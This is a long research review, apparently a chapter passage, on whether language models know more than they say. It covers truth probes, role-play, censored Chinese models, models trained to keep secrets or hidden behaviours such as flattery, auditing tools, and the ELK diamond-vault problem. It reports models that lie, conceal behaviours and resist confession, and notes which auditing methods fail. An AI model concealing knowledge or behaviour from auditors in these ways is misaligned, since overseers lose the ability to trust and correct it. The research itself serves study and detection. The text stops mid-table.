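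The comparison also favours the probe because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the task. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7% on BoolQ. A probe's lead over a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the task is therefore weak evidence that the model is concealing anything.

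### Answers that a model recognises but does not write

A fairer test asks whether a probe can pick the right answer to a single question from many plausible ones. Knowing that a model is generally unsure about a question doesn't help with that. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their definition of knowledge on this idea. Let A be the correct answers to a question q, W the plausible wrong ones and S any method of scoring an answer. Then

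K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| · |W|),

where a comes from A and w from W. K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score that uses its internal activations gives a significantly higher average K than any score based on its token probabilities.

The study sampled 1,000 answers from each of three chat models for each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a probe. The external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability corrected for length, and the probability of "True" when the model judged the answer. Gemma 2 9B produced these scores for a question asking which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

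| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer is higher for the correct answer in three of them, the probability of "True" in five, and the probe score in all eight. But the probe scores are useful here only for ranking, because all six are below 0.5, and a researcher who used that as the cutoff for truth would conclude that every answer was false.

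On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In every setting, the best external score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked to judge a suggested answer, so asking for such judgments recovers some of what the model fails to write. Other prompts might narrow the gap further, since Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few of the possible external scores.

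For about 7% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Repeated sampling would almost never reveal this knowledge. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the sampled answers.

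The result is strong evidence that models of this size have information they can't easily express, but it doesn't show that they withhold it deliberately. A model has no obvious reason to conceal who makes a bus. Gekhman and colleagues compare the result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and to the distinction psycholinguists draw between understanding a word and producing it.

### Playing Darwin

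A model playing a role may assert falsehoods that it can recognise as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each character, another model wrote 120 statements of each kind in the table. The table's examples are for Darwin and come from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of the study.

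| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: a luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false, so having the model play Darwin should affect their probe scores equally unless the role changes what the model treats as true.

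The researchers created the characters with a system prompt, with up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person, or by fine-tuning on 300 replies written in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its own and then to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice, which, like training on insecure code, makes a model malicious in other areas too. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

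They trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and put the scores on a common scale,

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false),

where s is the raw score and s_false and s_true are the averages for reference statements. A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. The probe lift is how far training raised the score of the false claims. The researchers also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. They prefilled a claim and objected that many experts disagree, or they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

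| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character replies | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on in-character replies, the models gave the character's identity in 98% of their answers to questions about who they were. But era-believed claims barely moved towards the true end of the scale, and the models seldom defended them. When the user challenged its claim about the aether, the model playing Darwin stayed in character but backed down, saying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Models fine-tuned this way defended era-true statements 65% of the time and era-false ones 0.5% of the time.

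Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says and that emergent misalignment also changes what it treats as true. But the contrast between 0.05 and 0.28 overstates the difference, because 0.28 is the average for only the two most affected of 13 categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. The average lift across all 13 was about 0.11, and for ordinary facts it was close to zero. The 56% and 82% figures do cover all 13 categories. The misaligned models also stubbornly defended false claims about ordinary facts, even though the probe scores for those claims had hardly changed, so a firm defence did not reliably indicate a change in probe score.

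The figure for Open Character Training comes from layer 30 of the network, whereas the researchers used layer 56 for the misaligned model. The figure measures how much more the era-believed claims rose than the era-false ones, and in layer 56 this difference was 0.20. Open Character Training also made the model deny facts unknown in the character's time 37.5 percentage points more often. Deep character training may therefore be closer to emergent misalignment than it appears in the table.

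Ordinary character training and emergent misalignment probably still differ after these corrections. The researchers fine-tuned one model on replies in the character of Ada Lovelace and another on bad medical advice, with about 7,000 examples each. The Lovelace model had a probe lift of 0.17 and defended its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 0.44 and 46% for the medical advice model.

### Plain-text probes in a chat

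The format of the text can also affect a probe's results. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain statements and applied them to statements inside a chat template, where the activations might differ for reasons unrelated to truth. To check whether the probes still worked there, they tested them on ordinary true and false statements in the template. The probes separated true from false with an AUC of 0.92 in layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in layer 24 of Qwen3 8B, compared with about 0.98 when training and testing used the same format. In layers 24 to 30 of Llama, however, they did no better than chance.

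The researchers therefore prefer layer 56 for Llama, but several of their results come from layer 30 and deserve less weight. These include the 0.12 for Open Character Training and the finding that a statement's probe score predicts whether a fine-tuned character will defend it. That relationship was already weak, with a correlation of 0.21.

They also tested whether the probe was detecting what the character would say. A second probe, trained to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements, classified 95.2% of them correctly, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore represents what Darwin would endorse separately from what is true. Moving the statements from the user's message to the assistant's made no significant difference.

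Adding a system prompt or a set of biographical facts lowered the probe scores of nearly all statements, but era-believed statements fell less than era-false ones. In layer 30 of Llama, the difference was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale when the facts described the right person, 0.67 when they described other characters, and 0.33 when the prompt contained encyclopedia text about unrelated subjects. Most of the apparent shift toward Darwin's mistaken beliefs therefore did not depend on whose biography was in the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive difference.

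Schouten and colleagues found the same kind of problem in smaller models. They placed a premise, such as "four children are playing in water", before the hypothesis that the children are wet, and measured how much the premise changed the hypothesis's probe score. Then they replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters. For many probes trained without premises, the irrelevant text changed the score about as much as the real premise had. Training on examples with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to roughly half or three-quarters of the real premise's effect. They also found that an instruction-tuned model was more likely than its base version to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflicted with its own evaluation. A myth could therefore get a higher score merely because a user has just stated it.

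### Scores that change sides

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that role-play could reverse a probe's scores. The researchers trained the probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the words "Yes" and "No" after factual questions. When a user said it was opposite day and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe began to score false answers as true. The researchers suspected that it had learned which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data.

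The improved probe still reversed some of its scores in other conversations. In one, an AI gradually came to claim that it was conscious, and in another it taught the user about chakras and finally called itself a god. Basic science questions mostly kept their scores, but on questions about the topic of the conversation, the factual answers scored as false. When two copies of a model argued with each other, the scores alternated depending on which copy was speaking. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think that the activations follow the role the model is playing, without any deeper change in its knowledge.

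This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of playing Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of a complete statement, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at an answer the assistant has just given, where the activations may encode what this speaker would say. Scripts that lead a model into a role step by step may also have a stronger effect than a system prompt. Running both procedures on the same model would show which difference matters.

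Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can change sides even though the truth remains readable. In this game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals they are always opposite, so

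AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals about a secret bit every time. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth on the final-layer activations from these lies. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on the same activations, as if the model had replaced the truth with its opposite. The successful probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so this probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt.

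Retraining a probe for each situation can also create differences. Across 14 system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu's retrained probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when the model faced rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. This matters for the historical characters because Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes after fine-tuning. When they used the original probe on the misaligned Llama model, the lift for atrocity denial rose from 0.29 to 0.48, so retraining did not create the lift. For Open Character Training, using the original probe reduced the difference in layer 56 from 0.20 to 0.04. The difference reappeared when they kept the original direction and adjusted only the scale, which suggests that the shift is real but its size depends heavily on the method.

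### Sycophancy and the use of the signal

A probe that works on facts may miss the falsehoods that matter most in chat. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected cases in which a model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, including definitions, facts and logic, detected these sycophantic answers less well in the chat versions of two Llama models than in the base versions. The AUC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

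A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, did well on each. The chat models' activations therefore still carry information about sycophantic answers, but post-training seems to have moved it away from the direction that separates ordinary true and false statements. If a chat model sycophantically affirms the Great Wall myth, a standard truth probe could easily fail to detect the falsehood.

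Even a probe that identifies the truth in every setting may detect information the model doesn't use. Schouten and colleagues found some sign that models do use it. When they shifted a premise's activations towards falsehood, the score of a conclusion that followed from it fell, by at most about ten percentage points. But they measured this effect with the same probe direction rather than in the model's output. Ying and colleagues examined the model's answers and found that shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general truth direction made its answers slightly worse. In Jayabahu's lying Gemma model, shifts along the direction that identified the secret bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

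## Which framing works on models known to withhold what they know?

Suppose a model affirms the Great Wall myth in chat but contradicts it in plain text. The model may have been withholding the truth in chat, or the plain-text prompt may have made it more likely to write as a better-informed author would. If the plain text had produced nothing useful, either the method failed or the model lacked the fact. To compare methods fairly, researchers therefore need models shown to have the relevant information by evidence independent of the methods being tested. They train some models to keep a secret and find others whose developers have trained them to censor certain topics.

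### Planted secrets and censored topics

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second follows an instruction written in its prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction says. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

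To check that the third kind of model had learned the user's gender, the researchers asked 400 two-option questions whose right answer depended on it but which didn't mention it, such as how much iron the user needs each day. The original model did about as well as chance. The trained versions denied having this information but used it to answer nearly as well as a model whose prompt stated the user's gender.

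The researchers know exactly what these models are hiding because they put the information there. But concealment produced by one round of narrow training may be unusually easy to detect, or may work differently from concealment in ordinary models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies open models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive topics. When a user asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse, change the subject or make false claims. Occasionally they answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the information. The censorship is not universal, since the Chinese models GLM, MiMo and Kimi answered the same questions fairly accurately in ordinary chat, according to a summary of the paper.

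The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and a true one, so the selection favoured questions that produce false claims over questions the model always refuses. They used ten of the questions to tune the methods and the other 90 to test them.

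To collect reference facts, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answer each question 20 times. They extracted the individual claims, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check them. This left more than 1,500 facts, such as the fact that Liu Xiaobo was one of the main drafters of the manifesto Charter 08.

The model under test answered every question ten times with each method. Gemini recorded whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact, and rated the answer from 0 to 100. Casademunt and colleagues call this rating an honesty score, but it measures how accurate and complete the answer is, so "accuracy score" describes it better.

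The occasional correct answers also don't prove that a model has all 1,500 facts, so some omissions may be gaps in its knowledge. Because the researchers chose the questions on which chat did worst, other methods probably have a larger advantage over chat in this test than they would on censored topics in general.

### Scores on the censored questions

The researchers compared ordinary chat with several alternatives, including these five. In plain text, the model continued a document that contained the question, without the chat template. For continued replies, the researchers prefilled the start of the model's answer with a restatement of the question. For continued user turns, the model answered the question, then continued a sceptical response that the researchers had begun as the user. For examples in context, they put 16 exchanges before the question in which the model had correctly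 answered questions from TruthfulQA. Finally, they fine-tuned the model for honesty on conversations about unrelated subjects, in which a user asks whether the previous reply was honest and the assistant answers truthfully.

The table gives the average accuracy score of a single answer and the percentage of reference facts recovered from ten answers. A fact counts as recovered if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

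| Method | Qwen3-32B, accuracy score | Qwen3-32B, facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy score | Qwen3-VL-8B, facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 42.8 | 68.8% | 17.2 | 26.5% |
| Plain text | 62.9 | 85.1% | 34.8 | 60.9% |
| Continued reply | 53.4 | 77.4% | 23.1 | 36.7% |
| Continued user turn | 37.9 | 53.6% | 15.5 | 18.4% |
| Examples in context | 66.1 | 85.9% | 25.8 | 49.7% |
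| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 77.3% | 40.2 | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary chat | 94.0 | 97.8% | 94.0 | 97.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini has an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers, so its scores are an upper limit rather than a realistic target.

In ordinary chat, Qwen3-32B refused outright only 6% of the time, but 37% of its answers contradicted at least one reference fact. When it completed plain text instead, that share fell to 17%, and for the smaller model it fell from 45% to 29%. The plain-text completions were much longer than those from the other methods that supplied an opening, which partly explains why they contained more facts. But longer text also has more room for false claims, so length doesn't explain the drop in contradictions.

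Examples in context worked about as well as plain text for Qwen3-32B but less well for the smaller model, which contradicted a reference fact in 48% of its answers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy began to fall when the researchers used 32 examples instead of 16.

Continuing the user's turn was the only one of these methods that did worse than ordinary chat, and it failed differently in the two models. The smaller model usually ended the user's message after a few words, so it gave little information of any kind. Qwen3-32B usually wrote a reply without ending the user's message, and the reply was almost always censored as well. Starting without the model's own first answer didn't help.

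Fine-tuning produced the largest change. Qwen3-VL-8B went from recovering about 26% of the facts in ordinary chat to 73% after fine-tuning, and the share of facts it contradicted more often than it stated fell from 44% to 20%. The training could not have taught the model these facts, because the conversations did not concern the censored topics and the assistant's replies in them came from a Qwen model. This makes the result the best evidence of how much Qwen3-VL-8B already knew.

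It is less clear that learning to be honest caused the improvement. On the ten development questions, training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. Training on Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2 did not help. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship training, or that the original Alpaca answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. Neither explanation requires the models to have become more honest in general.

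Plain text and examples in context also worked on three much larger models, which recovered these shares of the facts in ten answers:

| Model | Ordinary chat | Plain text | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy score rose from 15.3 in chat to 82.6 in plain text, a far bigger gain than either of the smaller models made. The larger models reasoned before answering in chat, but that probably isn't why they scored so low there, since turning reasoning on or off made little difference to the smaller ones. No method eliminated false answers in any of the models.

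### What plain text changed

The successful prompt changed much more than the chat template, so its success does not show that removing the template alone makes a censored model candid. The prompt presented the question as part of a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI system gives an evasive reply. A commentary then described this reply as the officially approved one, and the document ended where an unbiased AI was about to answer. On the author-mixture account of plain text, this wording gave most of the weight to an author who states the facts.

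The completions support this reading. Casademunt and colleagues found that ending the text with the unbiased speaker's name was very effective at making the model take on that persona. Completions that included false claims often presented them as what a censored system would say. The researchers also tried two other plain-text prompts on the development questions, one introducing an author who writes an AI assistant's lines and the other introducing a transcript of a conversation with Claude. All three prompts named a speaker, so the study has no result for plain text without a named speaker.

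With examples in its context, a model can become less censored without leaving the chat template. Qwen3-32B's accuracy also rose noticeably when the earlier exchanges were random chat replies that had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may be weaker in long conversations than in reply to a single question. If so, plain text could work partly because it is another unfamiliar situation. The examples may also have changed DeepSeek-R1's assumptions about the user. In its reasoning, it often mentioned the user's earlier factual questions before deciding what to say, and in one case it inferred that the user had an "inquisitive mind" without strong ideological biases.

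To separate the effect of the template from that of the speaker, a researcher would need to vary them independently. These are the available accuracy scores for Qwen3-32B:

| | Neutral speaker | Unbiased speaker |
|---|---|---|
| With the chat template | 42.8 | Not tested |
| Without the chat template | Not tested | 62.9 |

Let A stand for the score in each cell. The separate effects are

T = A(no template, neutral) − A(template, neutral)

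S = A(template, unbiased) − A(template, neutral),

where T is the effect of removing the template and S the effect of naming an unbiased speaker. The observed gain is

62.9 − 42.8 = 20.1 = T + S + I,

where I is whatever the two changes add in combination. The study measured only the total, so S could account for nearly all of it, or T could.

To fill the upper right cell, a researcher could put the same unfinished transcript in a user's message and ask the assistant to complete it. For the lower left cell, the model would continue a plain transcript with neutral labels and no commentary on censorship. Both prompts should be about as long as the original. The researcher could also put the same amount of unrelated text before an ordinary chat question to measure how much of the gain comes from filling the context.

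One result hints at the answer for the upper right cell. The researchers also tried system prompts that asked for honesty. The one for Qwen3-VL-8B told the model it was a neutral encyclopedia and raised the accuracy score only from 17.2 to 19.8, compared with 34.8 in plain text. Naming a trustworthy speaker inside the template therefore did little for this model. But the system prompt told the Assistant to be that speaker, while the plain text had the model write lines for someone else, and that difference may matter more than the template.

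In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) shows that the missing comparison is practical. He asked eight small chat models the same questions about themselves with and without the chat template, and also asked their base versions. With the template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer, such as that the speaker has no feelings because it is an AI. Without it, 36% did, compared with 12% for the base models. Claims to feel or experience something rose from 1% to 15% when he removed the template. The questions and parameters were the same, so the template alone caused this shift. The experiment tested how models describe themselves, so the effect on censored facts could be larger or smaller.

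Plain text can also produce answers that look censored. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) gave the base version of Qwen3-8B a short topic heading followed by either a true sentence or one of three false ones that resembled official accounts. The model gave the true sentence the highest probability for 14 of 31 facts, including eight of the nine with neutral wording but only one of the five with provocative wording.

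Sanchez concludes that the model knows the facts and suppresses them when the wording is more critical. The experiment can't show this, because the provocative sentences state different facts from the neutral ones, and summing log-probabilities penalises longer sentences. A base model may also just have been trained on many texts that follow the official account.

Even so, post-training also seems to contribute to the bias. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other topics, but the two versions still differed sharply on politically sensitive questions about China. This doesn't show whether the developers intended the difference. If some of the bias comes from pre-training and some from post-training, removing the chat template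 can at best avoid the bias from post-training.

### Judging their own false answers

The censored models could often recognise their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they showed a model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. They also trained truth probes on unrelated factual statements and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same answers.

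The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers that the judge flagged and the share of truthful answers that it accepted. Guessing gives 50%. The researchers left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly untruthful.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
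| The same model, asked about its last reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Truth probe on the same model | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B did nearly as well as the uncensored judge. The gap was wider for the smaller model, which flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers but also 29% of its truthful ones. The 29% figure is uncertain because the model gave few truthful answers.

The models made these judgments in ordinary chat, so neither the template nor the Assistant persona prevents a model from using what it knows about a censored topic. The models were better at recognising false answers than at avoiding them, much as Gemma could pick out the maker of a bus but almost never named it. Their judgments also depended on who appeared to have written the answer. When asked about its own last reply, Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 52% of its truthful answers untruthful, but only 21% of its untruthful ones.

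But a correct judgment doesn't prove that the model knew the missing fact. The question also covered bias and evasion, so the model could have flagged an answer because it sounded like an official statement. Asking the model to correct the answer would test this, as would giving it evasive but true answers alongside frank but false ones.

The probes have a similar weakness. Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether censored statements are true. But the probe for the smaller model separated true from false TruthfulQA answers with an AUC of only 0.53, close to chance, so its success on censored topics may depend on some other feature of those answers, such as their tone.

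### Where the ranking changes

The methods rank very differently on the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets. A small auditor model tried to guess the secret from each method's output. Continued user turns, which failed on the censored models, worked best, while examples in context were hardly better than a direct question.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods for uncovering hidden behaviours instead of hidden facts. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would rarely admit to, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time.

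The table compares the three studies. Its columns use different measures, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. For the encoded instruction, the measure is how closely the best of five guesses matched the real instruction.

| Method | Censored Qwen3-32B, accuracy score | Encoded instruction, match | User's gender, correct guesses | AuditBench, behaviours found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
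| Ordinary chat | 42.8 | 13.4% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Plain text | 62.9 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.0% |
| Continued reply | 53.4 | 95.9% | 95.5% | 51.6% |
| Continued user turn | 37.9 | 96.8% | 97.7% | 53.2% |
| Examples in context | 66.1 | 18.0% | 56.1% | Not tested |

Part of the reversal probably comes from the length of the secret. The user's gender takes one word to state, and when the prompt opens with the user confirming a guess, the model has little left to write except that word. An answer about a censored event needs several sentences, and Qwen3-VL-8B's user turns were far shorter than that. The training also differed. Cywiński and colleagues taught their models to refuse as the assistant, which may have left them free to reveal the secret as the user. In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the censored reply returned as soon as the user's message ended.

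The in-context examples differed too. Those given to the secret-keeping models showed an assistant revealing other people's secrets, while those given to the censored models were the models' own truthful answers. Cywiński and colleagues also think their models' limited context windows may have weakened this method.

Every method did badly on the models with a secret word. Continued user turns led to a correct guess only 7% of the time, compared with 1% for a direct question. The training had strongly suppressed the English word, and guesses were more often correct when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

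AuditBench's figures for plain text, continued replies and continued user turns come from versions in which another model wrote a wide range of inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write its own inputs, its success rate with each of the three tools was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. The agent often ignored the tools, and it never used plain text in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. How well a method works therefore depends partly on the skill and persistence of whoever applies it.

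How well plain text worked also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. Half of the models had learned it from documents that described it, and half from chat transcripts that demonstrated it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using either examples of discreet replies or a stricter method that also penalised confessions. With varied inputs, plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the models that had learned from documents, as one would expect if a model can continue the kind of document it was trained on. The gains were modest for models that had learned from chat, and mostly disappeared after the stricter training.

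Having a model write the user's side of a conversation sometimes worked because it exposed the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When the agent had this model write user turns, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained one. Both versions had been through the milder training against confession.

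Trying to make a model more honest can also produce misleading answers. When Sheshadri and colleagues shifted some models' activations along a direction meant to increase honesty, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

On the models that had learned from chat and received the stricter training, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve tools lowered it. Separate tests had confirmed that these models still showed their hidden behaviours. So if no framing gets a model to admit to a hidden behaviour, that is weak evidence that it has none.

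## Can agreement between framings recover what a model knows?

Researchers can combine several framings even if they don't trust any one of them. A completion depends on the likely author of the document, a chat answer depends on the user and the Assistant's training, and a token probability depends on wording and length. If these distortions are unrelated, they should partly cancel, and whatever the results have in common should come from the model's information about the question.

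How much agreement is worth depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose that three methods each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, that "Yes" and "No" are equally common, and that all three answer "No" to the Great Wall question. If their errors are independent, the probability that "No" is right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 0.98.

If the three methods always err together, the probability stays at 0.80, and the second and third methods have added nothing.

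### Inferring one belief from many answers

The most systematic attempt to combine answers is Smolin and Wilder's latent-belief model, in which a single degree of belief, z, governs all of a language model's responses to a case. They first use training cases to estimate how the response to each prompt depends on z. For a new case, they use Bayes' rule to infer likely values of z from the observed responses, then predict the responses they held back.

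In a much simplified version with invented numbers, z is initially equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the model answers "Yes" to any question with probability z. It answers "No", "No" and "Yes" to three questions. These answers have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if z is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if z is 0.8. The "Yes" makes the lower value less certain, but that value is still four times as likely as the higher one. The predicted probability of "Yes" to a fourth question is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

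For the best models, combining many responses adds little to asking for a probability directly. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from one stated probability, their predictions kept over 90% of the improvement over chance that they got from using all the other responses. For weak models, the predictions kept much less.

Weak models also gave contradictory answers. The researchers told a model to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another prompt, they said that missing a case was nine times as costly as an unnecessary test. In a third, they offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected value should switch from "No" to "Yes" at 10% in all three. The strongest model came close, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder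 suggest that such a model may still have one belief but convert it into choices differently for each prompt. It could, for example, believe an event is 60% likely and still turn down a favourable bet on it.

Some of the disagreement between framings is variation that also occurs within a single framing. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. Typically about half of the variation within a case depended on which passage preceded the probability. If a model answers the Great Wall question differently in two framings, a researcher should therefore repeat each framing several times before attributing the difference to the framing.

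### Stated probabilities and decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities can account for its decisions. The researchers asked the model in one conversation for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The researchers made no assumption about which outcomes a model prefers.

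One requirement is that the stated probability should contain everything the decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses 40 of them. If 45% of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 20% of the others do, the decisions contain information that the stated probability doesn't. The other is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense for a patient who has the condition.

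All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who had the condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. On the second test, nine combinations showed a clear shift in the right direction and six were compatible with such a shift. In the remaining one, Llama's decisions about fever shifted in the wrong direction at some point.

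Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models have relevant information that shows in their actions but not in their stated probabilities. Noise could explain this even if the models aren't withholding anything. If a stated probability is a noisy report of a stable belief, a decision made in a separate conversation is a second reading of that belief, and two readings predict the outcome better than one. Smolin and Wilder found that once they had inferred z from all 16 responses, a capable model's decisions added little information about the true outcome. Their tasks were mostly different from those of Yamin and colleagues, but the result fits the idea that noise explains much of the gap between actions and stated probabilities.

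Passing both tests wouldn't show that a model is honest either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its belief and choose decisions to match the probabilities it stated.

### The diamond in the vault

Agreement can also mislead when the model has no intention to deceive. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show under a given plan. The system carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor can forecast that footage only if its internal state reflects the tampering, so the system has information that the footage does not show. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is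 to make the system report such information.

The obvious solution is to train a "reporter" that answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. The training uses cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce: a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The table shows how each would answer if asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

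| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
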